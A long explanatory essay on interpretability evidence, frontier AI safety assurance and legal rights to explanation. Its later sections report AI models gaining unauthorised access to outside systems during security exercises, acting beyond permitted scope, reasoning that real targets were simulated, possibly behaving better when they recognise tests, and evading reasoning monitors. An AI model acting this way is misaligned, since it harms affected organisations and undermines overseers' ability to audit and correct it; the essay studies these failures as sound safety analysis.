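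An explanation can also be tested on new inputs that differ from the training inputs in ways that should not matter if the explanation is right. The non-linear maps worked on unseen sentences in the main experiment, but failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map that identifies where the model represents the order of the names should work for any names. Such tests are informative despite the theorem, which guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data and apply it elsewhere.

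### Whether single neurons are the right units

Researchers would have less freedom to choose a map if each neuron had one clear meaning. Barez and colleagues write that early studies of language networks found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers turned to weighted sums of neurons and to sparse autoencoders.

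Some recent work is more favourable to neurons. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's researchers report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still mean different things in different contexts.

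If these results hold for other models, researchers could more often use neurons as fixed units instead of searching for a map that fits. They still might not get a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues assigned every gate in their circuits to a single neuron and found hundreds of interpretations for the average circuit.

### Patching a path the network does not normally use

A patch can produce exactly the expected output without touching the mechanism that normally produces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output *y*. It has three hidden units:

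*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, and *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

The signal goes through *h*₃. Changing *h*₁ has no effect on the output, and *h*₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). A researcher patches in information from a run with an input of 5, where the values are (5, 0, 5). She replaces only the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂, rather than a whole unit, and leaves the difference *h*₁ − *h*₂ and *h*₃ unchanged. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so the new values are (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if she had patched *h*₃.

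The patch used information from *h*₁, which cannot affect the output, to switch on *h*₂, which normally does nothing. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network uses the sum of *h*₁ and *h*₂ to carry its input to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the task of choosing between two names. They used a program to find a direction in one layer's activations that would make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the other order. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened this preference.

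They also searched for a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Patching that direction reduced the preference by 140.7%. A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. When they removed the part of the direction that the relevant later components could not read, the reduction was 127.5%, and when they patched the whole stream, it was 123.6%. These three results are similar, which supports the claim that the model normally uses this direction.

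In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling the other direction an illusion. They show that even *h*₃, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal in the three-unit network, fails the test. Lowering *h*₂ by 1 and raising *h*₃ by 2 leaves *y* unchanged, so part of the *h*₃ direction has no effect on the output. With that part removed, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

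They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch that shifted the model's preference by 46.7% changed its answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They would describe this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a single layer that shifts the preference by almost half is important even if the answer stays the same.

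Wu and colleagues are right that a direction can fail this test and still be the one the network uses. But the result of patching the whole layer is harder to dismiss, because it means that the layer either does not carry the signal or carries two signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think the second is unlikely, because such a pair would have to exist in nearly every layer of this kind that lies between two communicating components. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the method can find such a direction even in a layer that has learned nothing.

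### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact helps in changing that fact. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

The researchers located each fact by causal tracing. For example, the model normally continues "Paris is located in" with "France". They added noise to its representation of "Paris" until it stopped giving that answer, then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability of "France" returned. Layers that recover much of this probability when restored appear to carry the fact. The researchers then edited each fact with ROME, which slightly changes the parameters of one layer to make the model assert something else.

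Edits were no more successful at the layers where tracing had located the fact. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain. Tracing still never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

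One explanation is that an edit can use a path the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME's edits to many middle layers of a larger GPT-2 model are nearly equivalent to changing the activations along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that could not affect the layer's output, the edit's effect almost vanished. So an edit can work in a layer that never held the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that models build up information over many layers, and that an edit to one layer can override the information from others.

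On either account, successfully editing a layer does not confirm that the fact was stored there, though Hase and colleagues note that many studies have used edits as such confirmation. They conclude that causal tracing shows where information normally flows, not which layer is best to edit, but they don't conclude that the method is wrong. A developer choosing where to edit would do better to try different layers and compare the results.

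### Compensation after an ablation

Ablation can mislead in the other direction, because of the hydra effect mentioned earlier. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which introduced the term, researchers disabled one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between words, and another partly made up for the loss. They ask whether the layer responsible for the output is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the one that takes over. The answer depends on whether we want to know how the model normally produces the output or what it would take to prevent that output.

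Networks often compensate for an ablated component, but only partly. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this across a million tokens in Pythia-1B and found partial compensation for many attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer), especially in later layers. The effect of ablating such a head therefore understates its contribution but doesn't hide it completely.

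Some of this may reflect how the intact model already works rather than a response to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that models contain counterweights, components that already oppose the output in the intact model. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the right answer's score, and a counterweight subtracts an amount proportional to that head's activity, here 1 point. Removing the head loses its 3 points but also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2. This looks the same as another component adding 1 point to compensate. In the two-names task, all seven heads that followed the paper's proposed rule were counterweights.

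A counterweight operates all the time, so researchers can look for it by varying a component's strength and measuring how others respond. A true backup may have little effect until the main component is removed, so researchers can look for one by removing the main components and then checking whether removing any other component does more damage than it did before. This works only if they already know which components are the main ones, and a backup might have its own backup.

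### When several explanations are good enough

Some people think an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which are expressed in different terms but give the same predictions. Any explanation that works might satisfy someone who only wants to predict or control a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence instead of picking one arbitrarily.

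This is reasonable as long as the explanations give the same answer to the user's question. In the network with two copies of its input, the circuit containing only *A* and the circuit containing both units give the same outputs under normal conditions. But if someone disables *A*, the smaller circuit's output is always 0, while the real network still produces its usual output through *B*. If the behaviour were dangerous and a developer had disabled *A* to prevent it, relying on the smaller circuit would lead them to believe wrongly that the behaviour had stopped.

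Some methods can provably recover the concepts that vary in a dataset. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, sentiment and topic always change together, so these methods recover a mixture of the two. The mixture may be good enough for detecting negative reviews in similar data, but an edit based on it would change the topic as well as the sentiment.

Researchers can also test a method on a network whose mechanism they already know. If it gives the wrong answer there, they have little reason to trust it elsewhere. But knowing every parameter does not always settle which answer is right. For example, Makelov and Wu disagree about a fully known network with three hidden units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate the coordinates of its hidden layer so that the disputed direction plays the role of *h*₃. They consider the distinction more meaningful in a real language model,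 where a similar change of coordinates would have to mix separate components. Success on a simple network is also only weak evidence that a method will work on one with billions of parameters.

### What a well-tested circuit supports

The circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to choose between two names is one of the most thoroughly studied in a language model. Wang and colleagues had proposed that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 then use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal in the residual stream between these two groups, and tested the direction they found in several ways:

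- Its value clearly separated sentences with the two orders of names.
- It was close to the direction that most affects which name the name movers attend to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, where two random directions would have about 0.03.
- The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal wrote to it.
- Patching it worked on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, and changed the model's answer 74.8% of the time.

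These results are strong evidence that GPT-2 Small sends the position of the names along this direction on sentences of this kind, and uses that information to choose its answer. No single test would have been enough. The misleading direction in the earlier layer also had an effect on new sentences, but the other checks showed that it was misleading.

The evidence does not show that this circuit is the only route. Wang and colleagues also found backup name movers, which behave somewhat like the main ones. The evidence leaves open what the same heads do in other kinds of text and how another model performs the task. A circuit like this can refute a claim that a model lacks some mechanism by showing the mechanism at work, but it cannot support such a claim by itself, partly because a backup may stay inactive until something disables the main circuit.

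## Whether confidence from testing is enough for frontier safety decisions

Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, decide whether to release them without anything close to a complete account of the models' mechanisms. Most of their evidence comes from tests. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), who work for the company Lexsi Labs, argue that tests are good evidence for some of the claims behind these decisions but cannot support others, however careful the tests are.

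On one view, tests can show that a model has a capability, or that its bias or errors stay within a limit under stated conditions. They cannot show that the model has no hidden objective or does not deceive people, because a model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same test results as a model that has none.

Claims about capabilities can be of either kind. A model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can. A claim that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon is an absence claim, because the model might underperform on purpose. Seth and Sankarapu accept tests as evidence that a model lacks a narrow capability, but not that it lacks a catastrophic one. A model could underperform in both cases, so the difference seems to be how much harm a mistake would do.

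A safety claim has been called "fragile" if outsiders can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it, though the claim may still be true.

### Five objections

Seth and Sankarapu answer five objections. One is that better tests, set out in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use), can establish an upper limit on the probability of failure that is reliable enough to act on, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. They reply that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions aircraft meet, while nobody has comparable knowledge of frontier models.

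Seth and Sankarapu partly agree with other critics that interpretability is too immature to help, so they want developers to try it voluntarily before any law requires it. They disagree with people who think outside evaluators simply need more access, because evaluators now use their access almost entirely for behavioural tests, and having a model's parameters doesn't mean they can interpret them.

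They think the strongest objection is that internal evidence might be just as fragile and only look more scientific. For example, a probe can detect something that the model never uses. They would therefore require three kinds of evidence that agree: a probe, an activation-patching result, and a comparison showing that the relevant direction or circuit appeared during safety training. They say governments should ask developers to claim less if outsiders can't reproduce such evidence.

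The last objection comes from researchers in AI control, who design safeguards to limit harm even if a model is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. Seth and Sankarapu reply that safeguards limit risk only while they work, and that whether a model has a dangerous property is a separate question. They are right, but a company deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how much harm to expect. Strong enough safeguards could keep that harm low even if no one knows whether the model has a hidden objective.

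The pilot study they propose also avoids the hardest case, which is showing that a model lacks a hidden objective. A developer would claim that its model reliably behaves a certain way in a given context, such as refusing detailed requests for help with biological weapons, and an outside verifier would check the three kinds of evidence against thresholds fixed in advance. But verifiers can already test refusals by making the requests, whereas there is no agreed set of cases for checking that a model lacks a hidden objective. The pilot would usefully show whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but not that the evidence supports a claim that something is absent from the model. Even the pilot is practical only for smaller models. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and limited patching could run in secure computing environments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that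 full patching on models above 405 billion is not yet feasible.

### How much a clean result lowers the probability

Their argument concerns what tests can verify, but people can act on less than verification. Suppose that a model has a 10% probability of having a hidden objective before anyone examines it. Let *p* be this prior probability, *m* the probability that a model with a hidden objective passes a check, and *c* the probability that a model without one passes. Then

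*P*(hidden objective | pass) = *pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)*c*].

The table applies this to some illustrative rates.

| Check that the model passes | *m* | *c* | Probability of a hidden objective afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test, and the model always hides the objective | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Behavioural test that would reveal the objective half the time | 50% | 100% | 5.3% |
| Internal check that catches 95% of cases, with 1% false alarms | 5% | 99% | 0.6% |
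| Internal check that catches only 50%, with 1% false alarms | 50% | 99% | 5.3% |

For the third row, 100 of 1,000 hypothetical models have a hidden objective. The check catches 95 of these and wrongly flags nine of the other 900. Of the 896 models that pass, five have a hidden objective, or about 0.6%.

The first row is Seth and Sankarapu's case, in which the test is worthless. The second row shows that their conclusion doesn't extend to models that hide imperfectly. The benefit of repeated testing depends on what "half the time" means. If each test has an independent 50% chance of exposing a model that has a hidden objective, five clean tests lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 0.35%, which is better than the internal check. If tests always expose half of these models and never expose the other half, five clean tests leave the probability at 5.3%, the same as one.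 Safety researchers worry most about the second situation, since a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the next.

The internal check is better than the behavioural test only because its catch rate is assumed to be 95%, and at 50% it would be no better.

### Why nobody knows the real rates

The figures of 95% and 1% resemble the results of a study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, in which linear probes caught 95% to 99% of a language model's deceptive responses in realistic scenarios and falsely flagged 1% of honest ones. These rates are for individual responses, but the example needs rates for whole models. A model with a hidden objective may answer almost every question honestly, which leaves the probe little to detect. An honest model that gives 1,000 responses will set off about ten false alarms, so auditors must also decide how many alarms should count against a model.

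Measuring a catch rate for whole models would require many models known to have hidden objectives. By the same calculation as for clean test records, auditors would have to catch 59 such models out of 59 to say with 95% confidence that they catch more than 95%. Researchers would have to create these models themselves, and an objective they train in deliberately may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. Measuring the false alarm rate would require models known to have *no* hidden objective, and no one can certify that about a capable model.

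The example's assumption that one model in ten has a hidden objective is also a guess. If the rate were one in 1,000, only about 9% of the internal check's alarms would be correct, instead of 91%.

Training can also change the rates after someone has measured them. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Internal checks have this problem too. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could train a model to have a representation that probes detect easily but that has little effect on its behaviour.

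### Audits of models with planted objectives

Experiments in which researchers plant an objective in a model and ask others to find it come closest to measuring whether testing is enough. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the system scoring its answers would reward, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not find it.

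Seth and Sankarapu cite this as evidence that interpretability tools help with absence claims. But the fourth team had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals, and either could have made the difference. The auditing test of natural language autoencoders, described earlier, separated the two by withholding the training data. The autoencoder helped the AI auditor, but most attempts still failed.

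A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (2026), is broader, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and don't disclose it when asked. An AI agent tries to identify the behaviour using different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that need no access to the models' internals, particularly those that use other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Interpretability tools sometimes helped. Some tools that worked well when researchers tested them alone did not make the agent more successful, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of their output.

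This counts somewhat against Seth and Sankarapu, who say they would revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. They would also revise it if their three kinds of internal evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests at identifying sophisticated misaligned models. *AuditBench* meets neither condition, because its models have planted behaviours and don't deliberately adapt to an auditor. But it shows that "behavioural evidence" covers a wide range of methods, and that a persistent search with varied prompts can find things a standard test would miss.

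None of these experiments shows when an auditor should stop looking. The teams knew that the model might well have something to find, and they could check their answer with the people who had planted it. An auditor who finds nothing in a real model has no one who can confirm that nothing is there.

### Anthropic's risk report

Developers make absence claims anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a model the company uses only internally, makes eight main claims about misalignment. The third is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Pervasive misalignment would show up across a wide range of situations, whereas context-dependent misalignment appears only in some. The company gives four arguments for the claim:

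- experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely
- experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment suggests that it is somewhat unlikely
- the particular processes used to train these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it
- the company's alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely

No single argument is enough to support "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them. As with safeguards, combining them adds less confidence if one hidden fault could undermine several at once.

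The first and last arguments share a possible fault. Both rely on the company not having seen severe misalignment, which is informative only if such misalignment would have been visible. The report supports this assumption with its first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, since a model with such capabilities could undermine the company's oversight without leaving signs. In the table, this claim justifies moving from the first row to a lower one. But it is also a claim that something is absent, and the report lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

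Anthropic claims less about context-dependent misalignment, saying only that the expected harm from it is low. This distinction is sensible because tests are much more likely to find a problem that appears everywhere than one with a rare trigger. The company also considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model did have unknown pervasive misalignment, so much depends on its claim that the model very probably has no such misalignment.

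Internal evidence plays a small part in this argument, and none of the eight claims is about the models' mechanisms. Such evidence appears in the alignment assessment, where Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) included "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of several lines of evidence. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also lists interpretability investigations among the evidence for Claude Opus 4.6. This applies the pragmatic view, in which partial internal evidence adds to a case that rests mainly on behaviour and knowledge of the training process.

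Anthropic also relied on behavioural evidence when it raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk is low. The value of this agreement depends on what the reviewers could see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have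 vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

Reviewers in this position can find gaps in an argument, but they can't easily discover that the company never ran a test or that the report describes a transcript wrongly. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators. Until outsiders have used that access, their agreement mostly confirms that the conclusion follows from the evidence the company chose to present.

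### Explaining what a model did

The cybersecurity incidents show how hard it is to explain even a single action a model has already taken. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. Anthropic's first explanation was that the models appeared to have believed the real targets were part of a simulation, because they had repeatedly written this in their reasoning.

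In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. By then the researchers had combined four methods: reading the models' reasoning, interrupting copies of the transcripts to ask questions, rerunning a model from a chosen point after editing what it had seen, and examining activations.

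The researchers first tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that its surroundings were real. They showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real only 1% of the time and called it simulated 72% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers asked the copies directly, while nobody asked the original. But that doesn't explain why the original so often reached the opposite conclusion, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

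The researchers edited the transcript to test whether the model's stated belief controlled its action. When they added stronger signs that the system was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its most harmful plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its intended environment in about 45% of reruns, much the same as before. So its stated belief could change a great deal without changing what it did. But when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The original explanation was therefore partly true, because certainty that the target was real stopped the model, even though strong evidence did not.

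The researchers also found that the model tended to continue whatever it was already doing. It never stopped in reruns without a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch. When they gave it a reminder, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since.

The evidence from activations was the least conclusive. Natural language autoencoders suggested that the model registered its environment as real in 44 of the 234 actions where its reasoning called the environment simulated. A second tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Anthropic says these results only weakly suggest that the model's statements did not reflect its internal state. The strength of the evidence from the 44 actions depends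 on how often the autoencoders give the same result when the model has no doubt that its environment is simulated.

In another case, an internal research model attacked systems outside its exercise, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because when the researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, half of the runs would end within about 120 actions. If the model's decisions are closely linked, a run that doesn't stop early might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is the case. An explanation of why the model stopped on that occasion is therefore a poor guide to what it would usually do.

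The assessment identifies several things that changed the models' actions, and supports these findings with interventions. It doesn't identify the mechanism inside the network or a single cause in the training. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment training reduced it.

Anthropic says it still trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is surprising, since taking the written reasoning at face value had led to a mistake. The results from edited transcripts seem more informative here because they corrected that mistake, though the edits could not reproduce the original environment perfectly.

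### Whether the newer models are safer

Some of the remedies didn't need an explanation. Isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented the incidents, and the company's new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour. The explanation matters more for judging whether later models still have the problem.

Anthropic's audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and could not be solved within its permitted scope, but the company has now added one. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was indeed simulated, Anthropic is cautious about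 using this result to predict how they would behave in the real world.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, met a similar problem in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better when examined afterwards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or the models may have known they were being evaluated.

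Both explanations fit the test results, but they have different implications for how the model will behave in use. If training caused the improvement, at least some of it should carry over, whereas if the model improved because it knew it was being tested, the improvement may disappear outside the test. More tests of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, but weakening the model's ability to recognize tests might, as researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They would need to know that their edit changed this ability and little else. The safety decision therefore depends on a narrow fact about the model's mechanism.

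### Written reasoning as a weakening source of evidence

Many safety arguments also rely on monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic tested a new monitor of this kind on its incidents. In the test, it caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5. The monitor could read everything the model wrote in that incident, but it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated and wrongly concluded that no one was being harmed.

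*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports a broader decline in monitorability. Frontier models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when instructed to. In tests where the institute told models to break out of weak simulated environments, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

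These tests measure what models can do when told to, and a model that can conceal its reasoning may never do so unprompted. But a claim that a model has no hidden objective needs more support than that. If a monitor catches 80% of models with a hidden objective and never raises a false alarm, a clean record lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 2%. If the catch rate falls to 40%, the same record lowers it only to about 6%. The record looks the same in both cases, so developers who don't keep measuring the catch rate may not notice that their evidence has become weaker.

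The decline also directly affects Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities, because a model that can plan without writing anything down has one of the abilities it would need to avoid oversight.

### What decision-makers have to understand

The person who judges whether this evidence is good enough may not understand it. Engineers have traditionally assumed that people who can write a good safety case understand the system it describes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is becoming unsafe, because companies make decisions faster than they used to and AI can write documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them.

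They say that a decision-maker needs to understand four things:

- the safety justification, meaning the claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe to deploy
- the system and the environment in which it will work
- the decision itself, in enough detail to be accountable for the outcome
- the way the decision has been framed, and why

They propose two documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is sufficient. It has to show that the safety argument is internally consistent, rests on evidence, and either agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it doesn't. It also has to list the argument's simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. The proposal draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding, which calls such simplifications felicitous falsehoods. Treating two safeguards as independent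 could be one. This may do no harm when both are very reliable and the stakes are low, but it could be badly wrong for a model that can recognise every test.

The second document, a Personal Understanding Statement, claims that the individual who decides has sufficient understanding, and supports this by showing that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise each of the four things. For a risk report like Anthropic's, one could test prediction by asking this person which conclusions would fail if models turned out to have strong covert capabilities. Someone who had read only the summary would find this difficult to answer, but answering it doesn't require any knowledge of the network's circuits.

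Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, and on the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that looking for weak points in the understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety case. They also devised tests for decision-makers, but no one has taken them yet, so we don't know whether passing them would lead to better decisions. The robotics company also needed a safety case for the AI model to build into its own, but frontier developers don't give these to customers.

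The Personal Understanding Statement must also record what the decision-maker does not understand and whether that matters. For a frontier model, this would include most of the model's mechanism. The decision-maker would then have to explain why the safety case still holds, which is harder for an absence claim than for a claim about safeguards or measured performance.

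## What laws and regulators ask an explanation to show

Developers of frontier models largely decide what their safety cases contain. For many other uses of AI, the law requires some kind of explanation. The rules differ in who receives the explanation and what it must contain, but none of those in the table requires anyone to establish a model's mechanism.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it must contain | Position in December 2026 |
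|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The subject of an automated decision | The procedure and principles behind the result | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear until December 2027 |
| US Regulation B | A refused credit applicant | The principal reasons | In force |
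| Colorado's AI law | A refused bank customer | The data that the AI used | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations that use a high-risk system, and their staff | Performance, limits and help with interpreting outputs | Start December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US exemption for medical software | The clinician | The basis of each recommendation | In force |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | The bank and its supervisor | Evidence that a model is sound and works | Starts 1 May 2027 |
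| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The European Commission | Model evaluations and risk assessments | In force |
| California's SB 53 | The public and the state | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force |

### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. Her attempts to find out why led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires of an explanation.

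The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give this information to a woman identified as CK. The company objected that doing so would reveal a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. In 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had complied, although CK had received no further information.

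CK sued again, and an administrative court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed a very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had led to her being refused.

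On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved" in the decision. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, which is simpler than explaining the model's mechanism. Sending her a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must provide the explanation even if the system is complex.

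The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation concerns only inputs and outputs, so applicants would get the same explanation whether the lender used network A or network B from the earlier example, although the two networks compute their answers differently. The court rejected a full list of steps, which an engineer might want most, because the right exists to help people state their view of a decision and contest it.

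The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be faithful. If the real assessment differed from the one the company reported to CK, the company also has to explain the difference. But the court did not adopt the expert's list or give CK the means to check the explanation herself. It only pointed out that she can check her personal data under another part of the same article.

A regulator or judge is better placed to check whether an explanation is true. When a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The judgment also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when trade secrets were at stake. A judge who has the formula and the data can test the explanation, but the judgment doesn't require the judge to do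 so.

The EU may still change these rules. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that in August the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

### Decisions that people make with AI

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. Otherwise, a lender could avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the model recommended.

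Article 86 of the AI Act goes further, requiring an organisation that uses certain high-risk systems to explain the system's role in a decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". This duty falls on the organisation that used the system rather than its developer. The European Commission's *Article 86* says the requirement applies when the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers systems used in areas such as education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, but not critical infrastructure. If a manager rejects a job applicant after reading a model's ranking, the explanation should therefore cover what the manager did with the ranking as well as the ranking itself.

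It isn't clear whether anyone can use this right yet. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, with no exception for Article 86. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so nobody has a right to an explanation. An applicant could reply that the EU postponed the classification rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that a company needs neither to explain a decision. The company's argument fits the wording better than the applicant's does, but it doesn't fit the reason for the delay as well.

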